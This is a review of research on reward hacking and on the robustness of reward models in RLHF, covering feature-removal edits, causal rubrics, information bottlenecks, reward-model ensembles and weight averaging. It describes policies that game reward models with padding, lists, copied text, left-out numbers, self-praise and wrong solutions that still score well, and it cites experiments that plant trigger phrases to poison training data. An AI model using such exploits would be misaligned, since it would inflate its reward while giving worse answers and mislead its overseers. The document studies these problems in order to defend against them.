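Eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of test pairs, but each did poorly on at least one pattern. One 3-billion-parameter model chose the sound answer only 21% of the time when the other answer's only flaw was that its caveats had been removed.

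HARVE edits the weights w of the reward head in three steps:

1. For each of a model's three or four worst patterns, it collects the training pairs on which the model preferred the flawed answer.
2. It averages the difference between the two answers' representations, which gives one direction per pattern.
3. It subtracts from w the part that lies in the space spanned by these directions: w_new = w − αPw, where P projects onto that space and α sets the strength.

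Suppose a head gives a weight of 3 to a correctness feature and 2 to a confident tone, and the flawed answers differ from the sound ones only in tone. With α = 1, the edit leaves the correctness weight at 3 and sets the tone weight to 0. With α = 1.25, the tone weight becomes −0.5, so the head penalizes confidence.

Liu and colleagues chose strengths from 1.10 to 2.50 for the eight models, all above 1, so every edit reversed the original preference along the removed directions. Reversing it may help on a benchmark in which the flaw always points the same way, but a policy trained on the edited reward could exploit the reversal, for example by adding needless caveats to everything.

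Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on the targeted patterns rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, although their results table implies 24.0. Fine-tuning the reward models on the same examples mixed with ordinary preference data helped much less. Liu and colleagues also state that accuracy on the other patterns improved for all eight models, but the table shows that it fell for three, by up to 1.9 points. Seven models improved on the hard part of RM-Bench, one from 44.4% to 65.1%. This check isn't fully independent, because the team considered RM-Bench when choosing α.

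Removing only a general direction for polished, elaborate writing lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each pattern's direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. The flaws therefore don't come from a single stylistic feature that developers could remove.

The team did not train a policy or run best-of-n sampling with the edited models, and lists this among its limitations.

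### Biases that survive the edit

Fein and colleagues use almost the same operation under the name mechanistic reward shaping. They remove a direction from the answer's representation h instead of from the head. For a linear head the two are equivalent, since

w · (h − αPh) = (w − αPw) · h.

The main difference is that they find the direction by comparing answers with and without a chosen property, whether or not the reward model made a mistake. For expressed doubt, they compared an answer with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding such doubt to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the edit reduced this effect. The edit also reduced the influence of an answer's position in a list for three of the five models. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at most.

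They also tested the length edit with best-of-n sampling. On general instructions, with 64 responses per prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate rose for four of the five models. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Best-of-n sampling is a tougher test than ranking fixed pairs because it searches for high scores. But it can only choose among responses that the original model writes, while a policy in training can develop new ones.

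The right removal strength, α, varied between models. Removing the directions for stated confidence at α = 1 raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At α = 1.5 the correlation almost vanished in all four newer models.

Fein and colleagues could not cleanly remove reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. They took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not lower this rate without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other damage.

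In the example with two features, suppose the direction for agreement is (0.6, 0.8), so it contains some correctness as well as tone. Removing it at α = 1 changes the weights from (3, 2) to (0.96, −0.72). This eliminates the bias along that direction but also cuts the weight on correctness by about two thirds.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards rise or fall with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. They expect this bias to also be hard to remove with a linear edit, because it is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

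### Describing quality instead of listing biases

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, turn the problem around. Their method, Crome, needs a list of what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and no list of biases. A language model writes the list for the task and creates two kinds of training pairs:

- **Causal pairs.** The language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, for example by inserting a factual error, and changes as little else as it can. The better version counts as preferred.
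- **Neutral pairs.** Two existing answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie.

Causal pairs use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

The ties are needed because rewriting an answer rarely changes only one attribute. If the clearer version is also longer, training on the causal pair makes the reward model reward length along with clarity. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, they still differ in length, but clarity no longer matters. Suppose the score is the sum of a quality term, which is zero for an irrelevant answer, and b times the length. The two scores then differ only by b times the difference in length, so training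 on the tie pushes b toward zero. The same reasoning applies to features nobody has listed.

But a reward model could also satisfy the ties by learning to ignore length only when an answer is off topic, and still reward it elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that don't have this loophole. The language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the pair again counts as a tie. Ties built from unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, but the matched rewrites did best on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models handle harmless changes such as paraphrasing. The reWordBench result would make sense if the loophole matters, though matched rewrites are also imperfect because the content never matches exactly.

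The team also proves that, under idealized conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. One condition is that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one. Their example of clarity affecting length violates this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the case the ties are meant to handle.

A 9-billion-parameter model that gives each answer a score was 79.1% accurate on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with an earlier data-augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from safety, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%. Crome was more accurate than RRM on most of the changes in reWordBench, partly because it was already more accurate on RewardBench. For a version of the model that compares two answers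 directly, accuracy dropped by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench with Crome and by 21.5% with RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to test Crome under increasing selection pressure, with GPT-4 comparing the selected answers. Crome beat the ordinary reward model 28% to 14% with four samples and 45% to 22% with 32. The gap widened because there were fewer ties. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of comparisons at every n, so the wider gap is not evidence that its advantage in resisting hacking grows with selection pressure. The team did not train a policy on Crome's scores.

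### Filtering features without naming anything

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, require neither a list of biases nor a list of good qualities. Their method compresses what the reward model can remember about an answer, in the hope that irrelevant details will drop out. It maximizes

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of answers, S its compressed representation and Y the annotator's choice. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information that predicts the choice, and the second charges for everything else. In practice, the second term becomes a KL penalty that pulls each answer's representation toward a standard normal distribution.

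Miao and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter policies and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Even when they reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the gold reward kept rising under InfoRM but fell under the ordinary proxy. In later tests with human preference data and a 7-billion-parameter policy, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of the helpfulness comparisons judged by GPT-4, and the ordinary policy won 12.0%. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary training narrowed the gap to 49.0% against 19.5%.

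The compressed representations also provide a warning sign of overoptimization, because overoptimized responses tend to lie far from those of the starting model. The team groups the policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest starting-model response, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. During one ordinary run, the total jumped between steps 600 and 700. Developers can monitor this number without a gold reward.

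*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with a method called CausalRM. It divides the representation into a "causal" part, which the reward head can use, and a "non-causal" part, which it can't. A second head is trained to predict the annotators' choices from the non-causal part, while the network is trained to make that head fail. Another loss requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, so the network can't just discard the non-causal information.

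InfoRM and CausalRM both have difficulty with a bias like length because neither objective distinguishes a cause of quality from a reliable shortcut. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, length predicts their choices, so InfoRM's objective favors keeping it. In CausalRM, length would help the second head succeed, so training pushes it out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction loss then encourages the network to store length in the causal part, where the reward head can use it.

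CausalRM did better in experiments than this argument suggests. On mathematics answers, its average score hardly changed with length, while other reward models penalized longer answers. Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen training answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then added it to 30% of chosen test answers and 30% of rejected ones. Compared with training on clean data, ranking accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. But they did not train policies with these poisoned reward models.

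### Similar accuracy, very different policies

Yang and colleagues trained policies on the clean reward models, and the results show how little one can learn from ranking accuracy. The table gives averages over three runs on mathematics. GoalRM is another method that changes what the reward model's representation captures.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Policy accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Ranking accuracy, new benchmarks | Policy accuracy, new benchmarks |
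|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

On the new benchmarks, InfoRM ranked answers almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with it was 33 percentage points less accurate. The reward InfoRM predicted kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. GoalRM ranked answers slightly worse than the ordinary model but produced a better policy. Ranking fixed answers evidently didn't reveal the flaws that mattered once a policy was optimized against the reward model.

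InfoRM failed in an experiment run by a rival team. Its own developers had tested it on dialogue and summaries, so the settings may not have suited it. Even so, its success with trained policies in one domain did not carry over to another. The gains of Crome and HARVE are less certain still, because neither method has passed a test with trained policies in any domain.

### Planted phrases and ranking accuracy

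Ranking accuracy is also hard to interpret in a test from *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper's calibration method replaces a response's score with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. The researchers added "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the preferred answers in harmlessness training data and "Sure" to those in helpfulness training data. In the test set, they added the phrases to the rejected answers instead. Calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones, which the team takes as evidence of less reward hacking.

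But Balashankar and colleagues also prove that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. If the planted phrase makes a bad answer score higher than a good one, exact calibration can at most turn the error into a tie. So the improvement must come from how they estimated the calibrated scores, how they counted ties, or some other difference between the models. A policy could still gain reward by adding the phrase. This test measured only ranking accuracy, though the team trained policies on calibrated rewards in other experiments.

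### Better benchmark scores and social bias

Choosing a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't reliably avoid bias either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models used to score answers, 24 of which had published RewardBench results. One test paired a continuation of a text that fitted a stereotype with one that contradicted it. Models with higher RewardBench scores avoided stereotypes more often for race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. Even the correlations for race and religion came mostly from differences between model families.

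An overall bias score can hide differences between categories. A leading Skywork model with 8 billion parameters chose the stereotype in 51% of pairs overall, which looks neutral. But it chose the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, compared with 43% for race and 40% for religion.

ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in otherwise identical sentences. But in the other test, it chose the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, the highest share among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. Its separate heads and verbosity correction had not removed this bias, which a developer who ran only the pronoun test would have missed.

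A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B was the only one of the five models that preferred the anti-stereotype overall, in 59% of pairs. It also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, so best-of-n sampling with this model might discard relevant answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test that or train a policy. Both preferences reversed when they explicitly asked for a continuation of the text. The model then chose the coherent sentence in 87% of pairs and preferred the stereotype overall, in 55%.

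## Do ensembles of models for the same target prevent overoptimization?

Developers can also build a same-target ensemble by training several reward models on the same preferences and merging their scores. This has reduced overoptimization in most published tests, and in a few small experiments it eliminated the decline in gold reward. But merging can't correct an error that every model makes, and models trained on the same comparisons share many errors.

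### Disagreement as a warning sign

Suppose several reward models start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons, differing only in data order and the random starting weights of the reward head. Their scores stay close together on responses similar to the training data, because the comparisons constrain them there, but spread out on unfamiliar responses, where the scores depend more on the random differences. A wide spread is therefore a sign that the scores are unreliable. Policies in training tend to move toward unfamiliar responses, because a reward model's largest overestimates are often among them.

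Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for merging the scores r₁ to r_k of k members:

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

variance penalty: R = mean − λ × variance of r₁ to r_k

The mean does not account for disagreement, so a single member that badly overrates a response can raise the reward. The other two rules lower the reward when the members disagree, and λ sets the strength of the variance penalty. The invented scores below show the reward each rule gives to two poor responses when λ = 0.5.

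| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Padded | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

By comparison, a sound answer that deserves a 2 gets a 2 from every member, and so from every rule. The mean ranks the off-topic response above the sound answer because of member 1's error, while the two cautious rules rank the off-topic response below it. The padded response beats the sound answer under all three rules because every member overrates it by a similar amount.

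The worst-case rule can also underrate good answers. If an unusual but excellent answer deserves a 4 and the members score it 6, 4 and 2, the rule gives it a 2, no more than the sound answer gets.

The worst-case rule also needs scores with a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. If one member happens to score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, it will usually set the minimum, and the rule then ignores the rest of the ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small term to the loss for each training pair,

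0.01 × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²,

which pulls the two scores toward opposite sides of zero and so fixes the constant for each prompt.

### Five small reward models against one

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' simulation with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels at random, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

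Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The final gold rewards of the 44-million-parameter ensembles were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, and the mean showed it only with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited real improvement. With noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, the ensemble policies stayed stable even when the team extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

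The choice of rule mattered more under PPO than under best-of-n. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the PPO policy trained with the variance penalty won 63% of comparisons with the single-model policies, and the one trained with the mean won 56%. With best-of-n, the figures were 74% and 72%. Part of the reason is apparently that the PPO policy trained with the mean found responses that some ensemble members scored too high. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew during PPO to about 2.5 times its starting value under the mean, but to only about 1.2 times under the variance penalty.

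Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Picking the best single model instead would have been difficult, because among the five 44-million-parameter models trained without label noise, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

These results are strong, but the simulation favors ensembles because random label flips contain no consistent bias that all members could learn. The gold model may have biases of its own, but it both supplied the labels and graded the policies, so the experiment cannot detect errors that the members inherit from it.

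One published example suggests that such errors exist. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated itself at length about a "major hub". The policies trained on the two cautious ensembles gave less repetitive answers, and Coste and colleagues consider such results strong. But the airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle, and one of these answers put it 43 miles away while the other put it 70 miles east of the city.

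### Same accuracy, different favorites

Eisenstein and colleagues used existing human preference data for two tasks, summarizing online posts and answering as a helpful assistant. A third task rewarded news summaries that the source article supports. They also varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

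The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out test data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged when used to select responses. When selecting the best of 16 summaries, two of the largest models chose the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

The team also used the other reward models to score the summaries that each reward model selected. Selecting from 64 summaries raised the average reward from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the model that made the selection. The selected summaries averaged 2.63 under models from the same pretraining run and 2.35 under models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the pretraining seed changed, but only about a tenth when just the fine-tuning seed changed. Models from the same pretraining run share many of their overestimates,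 so an ensemble of them will not detect those.

A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, served as the gold reward. By this measure, the summary ranked highest of 64 beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the ranking. The rate was 87.3% with the mean reward of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with the mean of five that differed in pretraining. Taking the lowest reward instead of the mean did slightly worse with the largest models and slightly better with the smallest.

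The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. The next table gives the final gold reward on the assistant task for policies trained with the smallest reward models. Both ensembles use the mean.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

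With a strong penalty, the single model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble hardly differ, because the policy can't move far enough to exploit much. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first and the fine-tuning ensemble next. The pretraining ensemble does much better, but its gold reward also falls, from 1.75 to 1.22.

With larger reward models, the declines on this measure mostly disappeared, as did part of the advantage of separate pretraining. On summaries, the two kinds of ensemble with the largest members ended at 2.37 and 2.36 under the weakest penalty, compared with 1.73 for a single model. But the gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the members and could share their errors. Evaluation with a PaLM 2 model that was not trained on those comparisons showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as policies moved further from the starting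 model.

### Five hacks that survive the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that policies had picked up in training, and found five that the pretraining ensembles did not prevent:

- On the assistant task, answers turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had this format, but roughly half of the trained policy's answers did.
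- Summaries of online posts grew to twice their length.
- Those summaries also copied longer passages, and the longest stretch of text shared with the post doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual support became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The list habit is the most surprising. Lists were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, so counting features in the data would not have predicted it. But the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more than the rejected ones, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.

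Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to where ensemble members disagree. Members tend to disagree about responses with similar scores, where small changes in their weights reverse the ranking. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same direction and give similarly high scores.

The team tested these five habits only with the mean, and the policy trained on that average still picked up the list habit. A more cautious rule might have helped with lists, since training on a single member raised their share to roughly half for only three of the five members. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, but even that score would have favored the habits that every member rewarded.

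### Several heads on one network

Five separate reward models need five times the memory and computing power of one, and pretraining each separately takes far more still. The least demanding alternative uses one network with several reward heads, all trained to predict the same preference. Three 7-billion-parameter Llama models have 21 billion parameters in total, while three linear heads on one such model add about 12,000 to its 7 billion.

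Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), using three heads and the worst-case rule. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using preference data with 25% label noise and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads largely prevented the fall and reached about the same gold reward as three separate models.

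This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a network. The separate models trained for three passes through the data and the shared network for one. After a single pass, the separate models did not prevent overoptimization. Ahmed and colleagues also chose three members because, they write, earlier work had found no gain from more. But Coste and colleagues had found a clear gain from a fourth, so a larger set of separate models might have outperformed the shared network.

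Such heads are likely to differ little, because they all weigh the same features. If the network represents a padded answer and a detailed one by the same numbers, every head gives both the same score, however many heads there are. For a fixed network, the Bradley–Terry loss is also convex in the weights of a linear head, so heads trained for long enough on the same comparisons end up agreeing about every feature that varies in them. They keep their random starting weights only for features that never vary in the training pairs. This leaves some useful disagreement about new kinds of text, but none about a shortcut that the data support. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak relation between the disagreement of such heads and their actual error, but suspect that this depends on the task.

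A compromise between separate models and a fully shared network is to give each member its own small changes to the shared network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, did this with LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. They chose adapters because a fully shared network "may considerably limit the diversity" of the members. All their ensembles had three members. The main results use the mean of the members' rewards, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from it worked about equally well. With best-of-n sampling, adapters and separate models did best. With PPO, three separate models didn't fit in memory, and adapters scored 4.35 on a chat benchmark, compared with 4.20 for linear heads.

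That difference is small next to standard errors of about 0.1, and the adapters also trained on the data in a different order. The team used GPT-4 to judge the answers and did not plot proxy reward against gold reward. Their results therefore support adapters more as a way to improve a policy than as a defense against overoptimization.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes PIRA, a method that needs even less compute. It averages one model's scores over several wordings of the evaluation instructions and over random variations in the model's reward head. This reduces noise in the scores, but the model's systematic biases can remain.

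### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge the reward models themselves. They fine-tune M copies of one pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then average the copies' weights:

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

Averaging the models' weights produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point have weights close enough together that the weights between them also make good models. It fails for models trained from scratch, so the method can't use separate pretraining runs, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

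In return, averaging the weights may reduce the influence of noise more than averaging the scores does. Ramé and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which each run learns feature j with probability p_j. With many runs, the feature's influence is proportional to p_j if the scores are averaged and to p_j² if the weights are averaged. Weight averaging therefore preserves 81% of the influence of a feature that 90% of runs learn, but only 4% for a quirk that 20% of runs learn. When the team flipped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

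Under the same formula, a preference for length that every run learns has p_j = 1, so it keeps its full influence and gains relative to features that only some runs learn. Ramé and colleagues interpret features common to all runs as the ones most likely to reflect real quality. Most of the five hacks above are counterexamples, because Eisenstein and colleagues found them with every member of the ensemble.

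On summaries, a policy trained with WARM, which averaged the weights of six reward models, won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single model. The larger language model that had labeled the training data judged these comparisons. The policy's control reward, which served as the gold reward, still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. WARM policies also did better than policies trained on averaged scores, but resource limits restricted that comparison to two reward models, so it doesn't show how WARM compares with a full ensemble of five.

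### What one more member adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the value of extra members. Suppose each of k members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k],

the same as for k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent members. If ρ is 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than two.

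The average disagreement, measured as the variance between members, is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. This and the error variance that remains after averaging add up to exactly σ², each member's error variance. The more correlated the members' errors are, the smaller the share that appears as disagreement. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, 40% of the error variance appears as disagreement and 60% remains after averaging.

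Searching for high scores magnifies the error that remains after averaging the members' scores. If this error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n sampling overestimates the chosen response by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any constant error for the prompt. For n = 64 and an error variance of σ² = 1 for each member, the limit is 2.9 for one member, 2.2 for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.3 for five with independent errors.

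Analyzing an ensemble's scores cannot reveal the error that all its members share. If every member gives a response a 4, its true quality may be 4, or it may be 1 and every member overestimates it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

Measured correlations between models' errors are high. Afrin and Shihab found that four public reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share. But they also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier language models from seven families, all much stronger than the reward models, were equivalent to about two independent votes when used as judges.

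A test on school mathematics checked answers directly instead of relying on a fallible gold model. Five reward models chose among 32 answers from a small language model. On 120 test problems, the mean of the five chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than the average single member, although 37% of the problems had a correct answer available. The worst-case rule and an uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, a difference of one problem. More cautious ways of combining the scores helped little here, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests. Coste and colleagues found larger differences using PPO with noisy labels, where members had more errors of their own for the policy to exploit.

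The most recent test with reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), used four evaluators from different developers. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The policy itself and three frozen models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, then judged each solution. The reward was their average log probability of answering "Yes".

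Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities penalizes a single low score more than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms corresponds to 31%. Even so, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the policy had found wrong solutions that still scored well with the group.

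## Does combining different attributes resist overoptimization or amplify it?

An attribute ensemble combines scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. Its members learn from different labels, so they might share fewer errors than models trained to predict the same target. Experiments so far have had mixed results. Training reward models on attribute ratings has made the models harder to exploit. But policies trained on a plain sum of many attribute scores have often raised the total while their answers got worse.

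### Opposite predictions from the same heads

Combining attributes may resist overoptimization because a policy has to satisfy every attribute at once. Suppose three heads each overrate 10% of bad responses, independently of one another, and a response earns a high reward only if all three score it highly. Then one bad response in a thousand earns a high reward. If a system samples 64 bad responses, the chance that at least one earns a high reward is 6%, compared with 99.9% for a single head. Separate ratings also help show why an annotator preferred a response, which a single choice doesn't.

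Combining attributes can amplify overoptimization when the same heads' scores are added together, because the policy can then exploit a mistake by any one head. The chance that at least one head overrates a given bad response is 27% with three heads and 65% with ten. Each head's share of the total shrinks as developers add more, so a random error matters less. But once the policy learns during training to inflate one score easily, it can keep doing so to offset losses on the others. Averaging also doesn't remove leakage that all the heads share, as the earlier padding example showed.

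Disagreement is also harder to interpret when the rewards measure different attributes. If models trained for the same target give a response different scores, at least one is wrong. But a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head can score a refusal differently and both be accurate, because the refusal is harmless but unhelpful, so penalizing the variance between them would penalize accurate scores.

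Yuan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with citations, using a fixed-weight sum of rewards. On questions that call for long explanations, a gain in citation quality from 39.0 to 44.6 offset a drop in correctness from 22.2 to 18.0. On another set of questions both scores rose, so summing rewards doesn't always cause this trade-off.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding one flawed bonus to a reward. A language model scored each response against a list of criteria, and the researchers added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks, with four different bonuses for each. In six of the eight runs, the combined reward kept rising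 while the original score fell or stalled. In the other two, the model rarely produced the feature and may not have discovered the bonus.

The policy began exploiting the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. On an instruction-following task, this happened after 116 steps for the favored words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and after 478 steps for self-praise, which was much less common in them. Six runs are few, but they suggest that a flawed score isn't safe to add just because it usually agrees with the others.

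### Attribute ratings in the reward model's training

The best evidence for resistance comes from SMORM, the joint training method of Zhang and colleagues. One network feeds a preference head with weights w_S and a set of attribute heads with weights w_M. With f for the network's representation of a response, training minimizes

−log σ(w_S · [f(chosen) − f(rejected)]) + ‖w_M · f(rated) − ratings‖²,

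where the first term is an average over preference pairs and the second an average over rated responses. The two datasets don't have to contain the same responses. For the final reward, developers can use the preference score alone (SMORM-F), the mean of the attribute scores (SMORM-L), or the average of the two (SMORM-M).

The main experiment tested this on unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 preferences, and on the HelpSteer2 ratings of responses already in that set, so the attribute heads added new labels but no new text. They then optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on that dataset supplied the gold reward.

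| Reward model | Gold reward under PPO | Gold reward under best-of-n, up to 405 responses |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Falls | Rises slightly |
| GRM, a reward model that also learns to generate text | Rises | Falls |
| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | Rises steadily | Rises, but less than with a preference model alone |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Highest | Highest |

ODIN's decline under PPO suggests that the policy could exploit flaws other than length. Averaging in a separate attribute model's scores helped against such flaws, but under best-of-n those scores were weak and made the combination worse than a single reward model, a problem that joint training avoided.

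SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, even though a policy trained with SMORM-F receives no attribute reward. The need to satisfy every attribute at once therefore can't directly explain its success, so the ratings must have helped by changing the features that the preference head uses. SMORM is good evidence for richer training data, but much weaker evidence for adding attribute scores to the reward.

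Zhang and colleagues connect the two with the bound mentioned earlier, under which a high preference score implies decent attribute scores. Once both kinds of head have reached their best fit,

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε.

The proof assumes a positive correlation between the two kinds of label, meaning that the entries of μᵀΣ⁻¹C must have a non-negative sum. Here μ is the average difference in features between chosen and rejected responses, Σ is the average product of the rated responses' features with one another, and C is the average product of those features with the ratings. Since Σ⁻¹C is the least-squares solution for the attribute heads, the assumption requires the mean score across these heads to be, on average, at least as high for chosen responses as for rejected ones. The constant c is then roughly the average gain in the mean attribute score from rejected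 to chosen responses, divided by the average gain in the preference score.

This condition is plausible for the training data, where annotators mostly chose responses that also deserved better ratings. But it only covers averages over that data, not responses that a policy discovers later. It also only requires the sum to be non-negative, so a large gain in verbosity could offset a loss in correctness. Finally, a higher preference score raises the guaranteed minimum for the average attribute score, but the actual average can still be lower. If c is 0.2 and ε is 1, preference scores of 5 and 10 guarantee average attribute scores of at least 0 and 1, but the actual averages could be 3 and 2.

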